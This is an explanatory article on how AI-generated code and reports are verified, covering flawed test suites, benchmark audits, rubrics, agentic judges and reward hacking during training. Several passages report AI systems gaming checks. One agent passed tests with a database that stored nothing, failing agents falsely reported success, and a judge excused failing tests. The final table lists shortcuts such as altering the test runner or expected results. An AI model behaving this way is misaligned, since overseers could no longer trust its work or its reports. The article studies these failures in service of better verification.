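Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. Another estimate has a different bound and a different argument in the two versions. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The differences matter only to someone who needs more than the theorem, such as a mathematician who wants to reuse an intermediate step from the paper that Lean may never have checked.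 The proof checker verifies the theorem, but human reviewers still have to check the written reasoning.

A Lean proof also doesn't show whether a theorem matters. The Hirsch question interested researchers partly because of the simplex method, a standard way to find the best plan under limits such as budgets or machine hours. In theory, the method moves along the edges of a polytope, and the new result rules out any version that does only this and always finishes quickly. But Huiberts considers the result's practical relevance limited. Real programs slightly shift the limits of the problem and use other tricks that the theory ignores. Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that one such version runs in polynomial time. The smallest counterexample in the construction also has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, a figure Huiberts got from an AI system.

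### How a code change becomes a pass/fail reward

Most software has no formal statement of what it should do. Instead, developers write tests that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test suite is a partial verifier, meaning that it checks only some of a task's requirements.

AI developers need far more tests than they could write by hand, so they take them from the public history of existing software. Suppose a user reports that a spreadsheet library crashes when it opens an empty file. A developer responds with a pull request, a proposed change to the code, that contains both a repair and a test that opens an empty file. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes how it turns thousands of such changes into training tasks:

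1. A program separates the repair from the test and restores the code to its state before the repair.
2. It packs the old code into a container, a sealed environment with all the software the code needs to run.
3. It runs the test on the old code, where it has to fail, and then on the repaired code, where it has to pass. If either run goes wrong, an AI agent tries to fix the setup.
4. During training, an agent receives the user's report and the old code and writes its own repair. The program runs the tests and turns the result into a reward, either pass or fail.

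Step 3 shows only that the tests can tell one broken version of the code from one repaired version, and the agent may repair the code differently. For example, the human developer may have made the library return an empty table, while the agent made it display a clear error message. If the report did not say which the user wanted, a test that requires the empty table rejects a reasonable repair, which is a false negative. If the test uses only an empty file, it also accepts a repair that still crashes on a file with column headings and no rows, which is a false positive.

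Both errors are common. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) reports that human reviewers examined a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real code changes, and found that 38.3 percent had incomplete descriptions and 61.1 percent had tests that might reject valid solutions. The review produced a cleaner benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later found that this version was no longer a useful measure of skill, partly because models had seen the material in training, and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

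OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then audited SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter checked the benchmark's 731 public tasks and models' failed attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly flawed. AI agents examined each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27 percent of the public tasks. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34 percent. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 percent and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The true share may be higher, since nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely.

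Most of the flaws were of four kinds. Some tests demanded details that the task description never mentioned, and others covered too little of the requested feature. Some descriptions left out requirements that an agent could not reasonably guess, and others pointed the agent toward the wrong behavior. Reviewers disagreed most about the tests that covered too little. The engineers found this flaw in 9.4 percent of all tasks, more often than any other, while the agents found it in 4.1 percent. It is harder to notice than a test that rejects good work, because the reviewer has to think of the bad work that the test would accept.

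The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 percent of tasks passed to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Low-coverage tests make tasks easier to pass and overly strict tests make them harder, so the errors partly cancel out, and fixing the tests could raise or lower the score.

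The Qwen Team built an AI judge to find flawed tasks before training. The judge can open the files, run commands and read the tests. It decides whether the instructions are clear enough to work from and whether the tests match them. The team's examples of flaws include instructions that refer to a private chat and a test that requires a typo in the output.

The team compared the judge's labels with those of human annotators. The version with the best overall score on matching tests takes a majority vote over three attempts and sees a few examples and the original human repair. It reached 100 percent precision and 83 percent recall on instruction clarity, and 76 percent precision and 87 percent recall on matching tests. Clarity is easier to judge because the judge can mostly assess it from the description, while matching requires it to work out what the tests check.

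The judge also marked tasks as flawed much more often when no attempt had solved them, so a task that looks extremely hard may simply be unfair. The team trained one model on the filtered tasks and another on the unfiltered set. The model trained on filtered tasks did better on two benchmarks and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. The gain on one of those two, SWE-Bench Pro, is harder to interpret because of OpenAI's audit.

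### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

Even a fair test suite covers only part of what developers want from a code change. They also want the code to be readable, to come with documentation and new tests, and to follow the project's conventions. METR has studied this gap twice.

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's changes passed the developers' own tests 38 percent of the time. METR staff then read 15 of the changes closely and judged that none was ready to merge into the projects' official code.

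Four of those 15 had passed all the tests, but one still lacked part of the core function, and all four needed better tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed, about a third of the time it took to write one from scratch. By that estimate, the agent saves time only if finding and reviewing a usable change takes less than about 50 minutes. But the fixing times are rough guesses, and four changes are too few to draw firm conclusions from.

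In March 2026 METR published a larger study based on SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 code changes (patches) that five AI models had written for 95 issues. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a patch, and they accepted it or requested changes, as in their normal work.

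METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68 percent. Expert review is itself a noisy check, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent to adjust for this. A model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would score 50 percent.

After this adjustment, the pass rate on the tests was still about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's standards, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem. When judged by tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but this fell to about 8 minutes when maintainers judged the work. METR warns that these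 estimates are unstable because most of the tasks are short.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked this in a small sample and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for one of 27 issues. False positives therefore far outnumbered false negatives in this study, probably because people had already removed many unfair tests when they built SWE-bench Verified.

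The study has other limits. The agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, as a human developer would, and METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the complaints. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks and may have recognized some of the human patches. The models are also old now. Maintainer acceptance seemed to be improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this estimate was only weakly significant. It shrank to about 4 points, with a very wide margin of error, when METR compared only the best models of each period. The study is good evidence that test scores overstated how useful those agents were, but it does not show how large the gap is for the models of late 2026.

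### A database that stored nothing

Developers could reduce these errors by writing better tests. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) that some errors would remain even if the tests were perfect. In their main example, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it when given the name. The agent's version ran six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program could compute each one on request.

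The paper traces this failure to two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they write down. Nobody had written that a database must keep the values its users give it, because it seemed too obvious to mention. The model gap is the difference between the conditions that a test assumes and those in the real world, where users save values that no program can predict. ("Model" here means a description of the environment, not an AI model.)

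Fixing only one of these gaps would have left the other open. Random test values would have defeated the agent's trick, but the requirement would still have been missing, so a later version might, for example, keep the data only until the power fails. If the requirement had been added but the tests still used predictable values, the program would have continued to pass.

A formal proof would not have caught the problem either. It could show that the program meets the written requirements in every situation the formal model allows, which rules out a third kind of error, the evaluation gap, in which a program violates a written requirement in a case nobody tested. Developers have completed such proofs for some real systems, including seL4, the core of an operating system. But proofs depend on the written requirements and the assumed environment just as tests do. *Who Verifies the Builder? (2026)*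 reaches a similar conclusion and leaves the other two gaps to human approval and evidence from the running software. Its method also hides the checks from the agent that writes the code, so the agent cannot tailor its work to them.

Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, sees a parallel with Lean, where a formal statement can differ from the theorem its author had in mind. The Hirsch result also shows a model gap, because the theorem describes an idealized simplex method and real programs work differently. Older engineering fields have the same problem. Lorica notes that a manufacturer cannot properly test a medical device meant for patients by giving it only to trained nurses. Likewise, every formula in the appliance company's market study could be correct even though the spreadsheet assumes that all German kitchens have room for the machine.

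Krentsel and colleagues think it is impossible in general for the company to close the requirement gap by writing everything down, because some requirements, like the repair costs missing from the market study, occur to people only once they see the result. Training an AI model to predict what people would approve does not solve this, since a model can match every past judgment and still be wrong about a new case. The paper recommends a second loop around the usual cycle of coding and testing, in which people watch how the software behaves in use and revise the requirements and tests. They expect human judgment and realistic testing to become the main costs as writing code gets cheap. The argument is strongest for software that has to deal with an open and changing world, and weaker for a program that sorts a list of numbers, whose requirements fit in two sentences.

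### Tests on longer projects

In practice, developers ask for one change after another, and each builds on the last. To test AI agents on this kind of work, Zeng and colleagues built 69 tasks with 5 to 15 steps each, 574 steps in total. The agent has two to four hours per step and always continues from its own earlier code, including its mistakes. In one task, it writes a program that runs Lua 5.1 code, then upgrades it through each version up to 5.5. Most of the tests also check that features from earlier steps still work.

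The benchmark reduces the requirement gap by using only projects where someone else has already written down what the software should do. The Lua task has official language specifications and tests. In tasks that move an old program to newer tools, the verifier compares the result with recordings of the old program's behavior. Expert engineers also compared every instruction with its test twice. These measures make the verdicts more trustworthy, but the benchmark covers only projects with unusually clear requirements. A company that wants a new product rarely has its requirements written down this clearly.

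The builders also tried to cheat their own tests, and several attempts succeeded at first. In one, the program stored its answers and returned them when the test repeated an input. This made one encryption function appear 194 times faster than the original, compared with 38 times for a reference solution that didn't cheat. The builders now change the inputs slightly on every timed call, which closes a gap much like the one in the database example.

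A task counts as solved only if the agent passes every step. Nine leading models tried each task four times. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 18.5 percent of its attempts and solved 31.9 percent of the tasks at least once. Of the 69 tasks, 38 were not solved by any model. Agents often passed individual steps. If all steps were equally hard and independent, an agent that succeeded in 18.5 percent of attempts, with an average of about eight steps per task, would be passing roughly 82 percent of the steps. Failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

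Test errors add up over many steps in the same way. The table shows a perfect agent's chance of passing a whole task if each step's tests wrongly reject good work at a given rate, again assuming the steps are independent.

| Good work wrongly rejected at each step | 5 steps | 8 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 92% | 86% |
| 2% | 90% | 85% | 74% |
| 5% | 77% | 66% | 46% |

A test suite that is good enough for one repair can be too unreliable for a long project. Giving credit for each step separately reduces this problem, but if the tests miss a flaw in step 2, the agent still builds the next ten steps on it. Retesting old features does not help, because the same tests miss the flaw again.

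Checking software is harder when no official specification exists. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team concluded that no test suite written in advance could cover what users wanted from whole software projects built from a loose description, so it had an AI agent judge the code instead.

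## Rubrics and AI judges that gather evidence

AI agents and human experts both need to know what to look for when they judge work. A rubric is a list of separate criteria that a judge marks one at a time. For the dishwasher market study, one criterion might be that every rival's price links to a shop page, and another that the demand estimate treats tenants separately from homeowners. For a financial model, the criteria might be that the operating margin is right and that its inputs come from the sources the client named. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team reports that rubrics for judging web pages made human graders agree more with one another, partly by reducing their preference for pages that looked impressive but did not work.

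### How people write and score a rubric

*DuMateBench* (2026), a benchmark of 200 workplace tasks for AI agents, had a language model draft the criteria from the task instructions and reference files before any grading. People then checked whether the criteria were clear and covered the task, and whether a judge could assess them. The rubric then stayed fixed, so nobody could adapt it to one agent's output. An AI judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4 and records its evidence, and a criterion it doesn't assess gets 0.

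The benchmark has 2,308 criteria. About 34 percent concern whether the work contains everything the task required, 12 percent how readable it is, and 6.5 percent whether its facts are correct and faithful to the sources. If all criteria counted equally, a market study with invented figures could still earn more than half the points.

*Trace2Eval* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, built its rubric from the reasons people gave for preferring one piece of work to another. Experts sorted these reasons into three groups and weighted the groups 50, 35 and 15 percent, based on their own judgment of what users care about.

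The weights determine the final score. In a common formula, which Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use as a training reward, desirable criteria have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. A piece of work earns the weight of each desirable criterion it meets and of each undesirable one it avoids, and the program divides the sum by the total of all the weights, ignoring minus signs. A very short rubric for the market study might work like this:

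| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rival's price links to a shop page | 4 | Met | 4 |
| The demand estimate treats tenants separately | 3 | Unmet | 0 |
| The study recommends a price | 2 | Met | 2 |
| The study cites a source that does not exist | −3 | Avoided | 3 |

This study scores 9 out of 12, or 0.75. A second study that handles tenants properly but recommends no price scores 10 out of 12, or 0.83. If the experts had given tenants a weight of 2 and the price a weight of 3, the first study would have scored higher. A blank page scores 0.25 because it contains no invented sources.

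A rubric without weights or some other rule for conflicts between criteria may not determine a winner. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that an AI judge can still choose one by implicitly trading criteria off against each other, and that its choice can match a human's. High agreement with people therefore does not show that the verdicts follow from the rubric, because the judge may have weighed the criteria as those people did.

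### How accurately a model marks one criterion

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 cases. In each case, the model judged whether an agent's work met a single criterion. The work was either a research report or a record of a coding session, and the coding records were about seven times as long. Human annotators labeled every case twice and settled their disagreements, which took about 500 hours.

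The scores are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that a judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. A judge that always answers "met" scores 50. On research reports, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7, and the human annotators averaged 94.5 against the final labels. On coding sessions, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4, and people scored 90.5. Newer models may do better.

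However, the criteria were unusually well written. Peng and colleagues removed about 6 percent of the original ones, including those that asked for a preference, combined several conditions or depended on missing information. One removed criterion required the "most up-to-date" information but gave no date to measure it against. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how a model would judge whether a market study gives enough weight to plumbing.

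Small error rates also add up over a long rubric, as they do over the steps of a long software project. A judge that is right about each criterion 95 percent of the time would mark all of a 26-item rubric correctly only about a quarter of the time. Some errors matter more than others. In one of the paper's examples, a coding assistant had hidden instructions not to reveal password-like keys or mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused but cited the rule. The judge still marked it as having avoided disclosing its instructions, apparently because refusing was correct.

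Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a judge marked a criterion as met and three stronger models all disagreed. In 36 percent, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35 percent, the judge credited something the response only implied or left out. In the other 29 percent, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. A weak judge made about seven times as many errors as a strong one, but the three kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting criteria that have several parts into separate ones should help with the first kind.

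Rewording the instructions can also help, as long as people check the result. The AI judge in *Trace2Eval* did not match human scores well enough when given the human graders' rubric. The team rewrote the judge's scoring instructions over several rounds, leaving the criteria, weights and human scores unchanged, until it agreed with people on several criteria as closely as people agreed with one another. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tried to clarify rubrics without using human scores. The AI judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people. Agreement among AI judges is therefore poor evidence that they are right, since they may all misread a criterion in the same way.

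AI judges' average scores over many tasks can match human judgment much better than their individual verdicts do. The Qwen Team had AI judges grade web pages that eight models had built for 671 tasks, with about 26 criteria per task. The judges' ranking of the models was close to the human ranking, with a correlation between 0.81 and 0.91, where 1 means the same order. But when comparing two pages directly, the judges agreed with people only 34 to 41 percent of the time. Such a judge could help a developer compare models, but it is not reliable enough for choosing between two pages.

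### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can mark every criterion correctly and still approve bad work, because a rubric, like a test suite, can omit a requirement. For example, a market study that ignores repair costs loses no points if the rubric doesn't list them.

Mahmoud and colleagues separated this problem from grading errors. They trained a small model to answer medical and scientific questions, using a rubric and a strong judge. Other strong judges then compared its answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model's answers when they had the rubric and the original's when they did not. The trained model improved mostly in completeness, while its factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined. Most of the gains came on criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, which longer answers with more claims can satisfy more easily. Training probably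 widened the gap between judgments made with and without the rubric, but a better judge could not have closed it, because the judge was following the rubric.

Whether the judge marks each criterion correctly is therefore a separate question from whether the rubric contains the right criteria. Peng and colleagues' results, like most tests of AI judges, concern only the marking.

### SAURON, a judge that checks the record

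Some criteria cannot be marked from the finished work alone. If a study says its prices came from real shops, a judge who reads only the study cannot tell whether the agent opened the shops' websites. An agentic judge can check by opening files, running code and searching the trace, which is the record of what the agent did.

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built an agentic judge called SAURON. They explain it with an agent that had to track a user's February spending and update a report about saving for a house. The agent replied only that it had updated the report, but the trace contained 51 events and the rubric 30 criteria. SAURON grades such work in four steps:

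1. A small model sorts the criteria into groups that probably depend on the same evidence. It also writes a short guide to the run, which can direct the search but does not count as evidence.
2. For each group, an investigator (a session of the main judging model) searches the trace and the final state, meaning the files and data that exist after the agent has finished. Its queries are bounded, so each returns only a limited amount of text. It might search the trace for bank lookups, for example, and then open only the one it needs.
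3. The investigator submits each fact it finds as a claim, with the location of the source. Where it can, a program compares a simple claim, such as a stored amount, with the source directly. If a claim needs interpretation, a separate model call sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's earlier reasoning cannot influence it.
4. The investigator proposes a verdict on each criterion, and a final check accepts it only if verified claims support it. The verdict comes with a receipt that lists these claims and their sources, which a human reviewer can look up.

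One criterion required the Amazon total in the saved report to match the account data. The investigator found $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the data the agent had retrieved, so it marked the criterion as unmet. SAURON also marks a criterion as unmet if it reaches its budget before deciding.

Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON on 100 personal-assistant tasks with 2,586 criteria, about 30 percent of which human graders had marked as unmet. They measured how well each judge found these unmet criteria with the F1 score, which combines two numbers. Here precision is the share of the judge's "unmet" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of all truly unmet criteria that it finds:

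F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 10 criteria are unmet and a judge flags 12, 9 of them correctly, its precision is 0.75 (9/12), its recall is 0.9 (9/10), and its F1 is about 0.82. SAURON had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.97, so it missed about 3 percent of the unmet criteria. The table compares five judges, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Judge | What it can inspect | F1 | Cost per task |
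|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | Final state and trace | 0.96 | $2.98 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | $3.88 |
| Archipelago | Changes to the state | 0.92 | $20.58 |
| Autorubric | Only the agent's reply | 0.65 | $0.76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and trace | 0.52 | $2.35 |

Access to the trace was not enough, since Agent-as-a-Judge had it and did worst. But SAURON's F1 fell by 0.15 without it in a smaller test. Skipping the independent check of claims lowered SAURON's F1 by only 0.03 and made it 40 percent cheaper. Giving the model the whole trace instead of using bounded queries raised F1 by 0.01 and tripled the cost.

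SAURON's grades differed from the final human labels on 65 criteria, or 2.5 percent. The two human graders had disagreed on 5 percent before a senior colleague settled the differences. In 48 of the 65 cases SAURON applied the criterion more strictly than people did, for example by failing a criterion over one minor clause. All but three of the 65 disagreements were about what the criterion meant, not about the evidence, so better searching would hardly have reduced them. Clearer criteria might have.

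The team also planted faults in recorded runs, such as a claim that the agent had done something it hadn't, or a change the agent made that was missing from the saved data. Each of the 637 faulty runs had a matching clean run. SAURON caught 97 percent of the faults and raised false alarms on 2 percent of the clean runs. Gandalf caught 74 percent and raised false alarms on 7 percent, even when given the full trace.

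In this test, SAURON always had a criterion that described the behavior in question. It did much worse on TRAIL, a benchmark of real agent errors, where the criteria only ruled out 21 general types of error. On the larger part of TRAIL, SAURON's F1 was 0.53, against 0.46 for the next best judge, and it identified both the place and the type of 44 percent of the errors. On a smaller set of software tasks, it did so for 10 percent. The TRAIL scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, but they suggest that a judge finds a fault much more easily when the rubric names it.

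SAURON's results are strong evidence that a model can grade work against a good rubric about as reliably as people can, at least for personal-assistant tasks that one agent carried out. The tests don't show whether SAURON could write the rubric, or whether it would stay reliable as a training reward, when the model being trained might learn to leave text in the trace that misleads SAURON.

### A judge that writes its own checklist

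The Qwen Team's evaluator for whole software projects receives a description of the software and the finished code. It writes its own checklist of functions from the description, tests each one, and reports the share that passed and an overall score. The team again used each project's original tests as the reference.

The first instructions asked the evaluator for a checklist and a code review. It often read the code without running it, and passed code that looked plausible but did not work. The team then changed the instructions five times. The table shows how often the evaluator picked the best of up to four projects, using the same model each time.

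| Version | Main change to the instructions | Picked the best project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run tests instead of only reading the code | 57.9% |
| 2 | Test the whole program from start to finish | 63.9% |
| 3 | Do not repair the code, reuse its tests or excuse its failures | 62.4% |
| 4 | Read only the parts of the code that matter | 67.4% |
| 5 | Follow long lists of forbidden commands and extra steps | 59.6% |

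Each change responded to a recurring fault. Without the second change, the evaluator gave high scores to projects that could not start, because it had tested functions only one at a time. Without the third, it sometimes repaired the code before grading it, or dismissed a failing test by arguing that the program's behavior was acceptable. By the fourth version, the evaluator no longer filled its limited working memory with code it did not need. The fifth version gave worse results, probably because the model could not follow so many rules at once.

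The improvement is less certain than it appears in the table. The evaluator picked the wrong project less often with version 4 than with version 1, but each wrong pick lowered the test score by roughly a third more, so the average loss over all tasks barely changed (0.089 against 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1). A newer Qwen model's accuracy also varied by about 10 points between repeated runs, so differences of a few points may be noise. Switching to Claude Opus 4.7, which picked correctly 70.4 percent of the time, reduced the loss more, to 0.052.

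The team relied on the overall score because it found that this score tracked the original tests better than the share of checklist items passed did. That was true for version 4, but in the first three versions the share of items passed correlated more closely with the tests. The evaluator's checklists may have been about as informative as its overall impression, at least until the team tuned the instructions.

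The team then used the evaluator to choose training examples, keeping the roughly 9,100 of 19,050 attempts at building software projects that had an overall score of 8 or more. A model trained on these scored 23.5 on a software benchmark, against 21.6 for a model trained on a random sample of the same size and 24.8 for one trained on all 19,050 attempts. Choosing examples with the evaluator was therefore 1.9 points better than choosing them at random, but worse than using every attempt. Even the 1.9-point gain is uncertain, because the score of the model trained on every attempt moved by two to four points between successive checkpoints.

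### Finding errors without a rubric

The appliance company may have neither a rubric nor a model stronger than the one that wrote its market study. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation. The same model attempts each task ten times and then, as verifier, compares the attempts to decide what to check.

In the paper's example, the task is to find a company's revenue in 2025. Two attempts give 100 million, from a draft report, and a third gives 120 million, from the final one. All three give the amount in dollars. One session of the model, the resolver, investigates the disagreement, finds that the final report replaced the draft, and chooses 120 million. Another, the challenger, checks what all three attempts agree on and finds that the company reports in euros. A third session weighs both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and revises it. Each finding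 comes with its evidence.

To see how much disagreement between attempts can reveal, Zhang and colleagues examined 1,692 claims in Claude Opus 4.8's answers to banking, law and consulting tasks. They used the tasks' rubrics for this analysis but kept them from the verifier. All ten attempts agreed on 917 claims, and 34 percent of these were wrong, including points that every attempt left out. The attempts differed on the other 775 claims. At least one attempt was right on 74 percent of these, but the most common answer was right on only 47 percent. A company that asked ten times and took the majority view would therefore often discard a correct answer, and would have no warning of the errors that all ten attempts shared.

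VeriHarness raised the average score on five benchmarks by 6.2 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 47.2 to 53.4, and by 6.4 points for Claude Opus 4.8. Choosing among each model's attempts without revising them raised the scores by 4.4 and 4.1 points. Always choosing the best attempt would have raised them by 15.5 and 13.5 points, so VeriHarness's choices achieved less than a third of the possible gain. An agent with the same access to files but no special procedure gained about half as much as VeriHarness did from choosing alone.

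Nearly all of the gain from choosing came where the attempts disagreed. On the banking, law and consulting tasks, the chosen attempt scored 6.1 points above the average attempt when the ten gave different answers, but only 0.6 points above it when they gave the same one. Only the challenger can find an error that the attempts share. In about 70 percent of the shared errors it missed, it confirmed a correct intermediate result, but the mistake came in a later step. It never rejected a claim that all ten attempts had right.

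A model can find some of its own errors because checking is a different task from writing. While writing, it may never consider whether a report it uses is a draft, but seeing two attempts give conflicting figures gives it a reason to. When the attempts agree, it has no such prompt, so the verifier needs to know in advance how such work tends to go wrong. Zhang and colleagues provided this knowledge in short written guides, one of which tells the verifier to look for documents that no attempt opened.

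The model also wrote its own guides from its graded failures. These did better than the human-written guides on unseen tasks of the same kinds. The best results came from letting the model improve the human-written guides, which added 6.8 points on the professional tasks and 3.7 on spreadsheets. On both kinds of task, the model learned not to count a recalculation as confirmation merely because it matched the other attempts. To learn this, it had to see which items the graders had marked wrong. VeriHarness can work on a new task without a rubric or answer key, but its best version depended on having them for earlier tasks.

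### Combining many weak judges

If a model tends to miss its own errors, using different models as judges might help. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) tests how far this can go. In the paper, "generation–verification gap" means how often a model produces a right answer that the verifier then fails to pick, not the difference in resources needed to produce and check work.

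Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized model, answered each question 100 times on four sets of mathematics and exam questions. On average, its first answer was right 68.4 percent of the time, and at least one of the 100 was right for 91.9 percent of the questions. Choosing the most common answer got 72.2 percent right, 19.7 points below that maximum. Weaver, a system that combines 33 AI judges and reward models, got 87.7 percent right, 4.2 points below it.

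Weaver does this by giving more weight to the more accurate judges. A simple average of the ten reward models that ranked highest on another benchmark got only 69.1 percent right, since it counted poor judges as much as good ones. Finding out which judges are accurate normally takes many graded answers, but Weaver estimates their accuracy mostly from how often they agree with one another.

The method is easiest to see in a simplified case. Suppose half of the answers are right, and each judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. Let *x* be twice a judge's accuracy minus 1, so that a perfect judge has *x* = 1 and a judge that guesses has *x* = 0. If the judges' errors are independent, judges A and B agree on this share of the answers:

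(1 + *x*ᴬ*x*ᴮ)/2

If judges A, B and C are 90, 80 and 60 percent accurate, A and B agree on 74 percent of the answers, A and C on 58 percent, and B and C on 56 percent. Anyone who knows these agreement rates can calculate the three accuracies without an answer key. Weaver does something similar for many judges, after removing those that appear poor. It needs the correct answers to about 1 percent of the questions to estimate how often an answer is right.

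The calculation fails if judges make the same mistakes. Suppose B and C are copies of one judge that is 60 percent accurate, and A is still 90 percent accurate. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with A on 58 percent of answers. The equations then give an accuracy of 100 percent for the copies and only 58 percent for A. Real judges are rarely copies, but many were trained on similar data. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional judge helped less, which they attribute partly to biases judges share on hard questions.

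Hard-to-spot errors may also become more common as the models producing the work improve. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. The models caught a much smaller share of wrong answers when those answers came from stronger models. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking them too, but not on easy problems, and on the hardest problems only models above a certain level of ability checked well. The models are now old and the problems had known answers, so the exact pattern may not hold for current agents and long reports.

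Weaver's 4.2-point gap was also measured on questions with a single right answer, where 100 attempts usually include a correct one. On the long tasks that Zhang and colleagues studied, the attempts chosen with VeriHarness still scored 9 to 11 points below the best of ten. Even choosing the best attempt every time would have given an average score of about 63. If every attempt at the market study overlooks the plumbing in rented flats, no weighting of the judges' votes can select one that mentions it.

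## What training does to a verifier

Weaver graded answers from a model that never learned from the grades, so the model could not adapt to Weaver's mistakes. A model trained on a verifier's grades can learn to score well by exploiting flaws in the check instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. This requires no intent to cheat, because training reinforces any attempt that scores well.

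### A flaw that one attempt in a thousand hits

Suppose a developer trains a model to write market studies and rewards every study that an AI judge accepts. The judge does well on ordinary studies but accepts any study that contains a certain kind of meaningless table, which the model writes once in a thousand attempts. A developer who tries the judge on 300 ordinary studies has a 74 percent chance of never seeing such a table. But the chance that at least one turns up in 1,000 training attempts is

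1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Training runs are often much longer than that. In 40,000 attempts, the developer should expect about 40 such studies even if training did nothing to encourage them.

Training does encourage them, most strongly on hard tasks. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at each study. If the judge accepts only the attempt with the table, that attempt's normalized reward is about +3.9. If the judge also accepts eight good studies, that falls to about +0.9. In coding experiments, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, found that early exploitation emerged 2.4 times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. The process also speeds up as the table becomes more common. If the table becomes ten times as common, the share of 16-attempt groups that contain one rises from 1.6 to 15 percent.

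However, a rare flaw does not always spread. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. They varied only how many problems shared a wrong answer, so the verifier's false-positive rate stayed the same. Before training, about 13 percent of the accepted answers were wrong. When every problem had its own wrong answer, training cut this to 2.5 percent. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, it averaged 16 percent after training.

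The difference arises because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes the model more likely to give it on all of them, and rejecting it makes the model less likely to. The rise to 16 percent is uncertain, since the ten runs ranged from 2 to 56 percent, but with larger training steps all ten runs ended well above where they began. For the market studies, a meaningless table that passes on any topic is therefore more dangerous than an error in one study's answer key.

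Li and colleagues suggest this may explain why earlier studies disagree. Some found that verifiers with error rates of up to 20 percent hardly hurt training, while others found that training amplified a small amount of cheating. It also affects which errors to fix first. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to final accuracies up to 38 points apart.

### Shortcuts in coding tasks

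For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team looked for shortcuts in its own training runs, which rewarded a model if its code passed the tests. The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and turned off internet access for tasks that did not need it. An automated review then compared the pass rate for each type of shortcut with the overall pass rate of 60.0 percent.

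| Behavior | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing the repair around the checker | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the system that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Altering the expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

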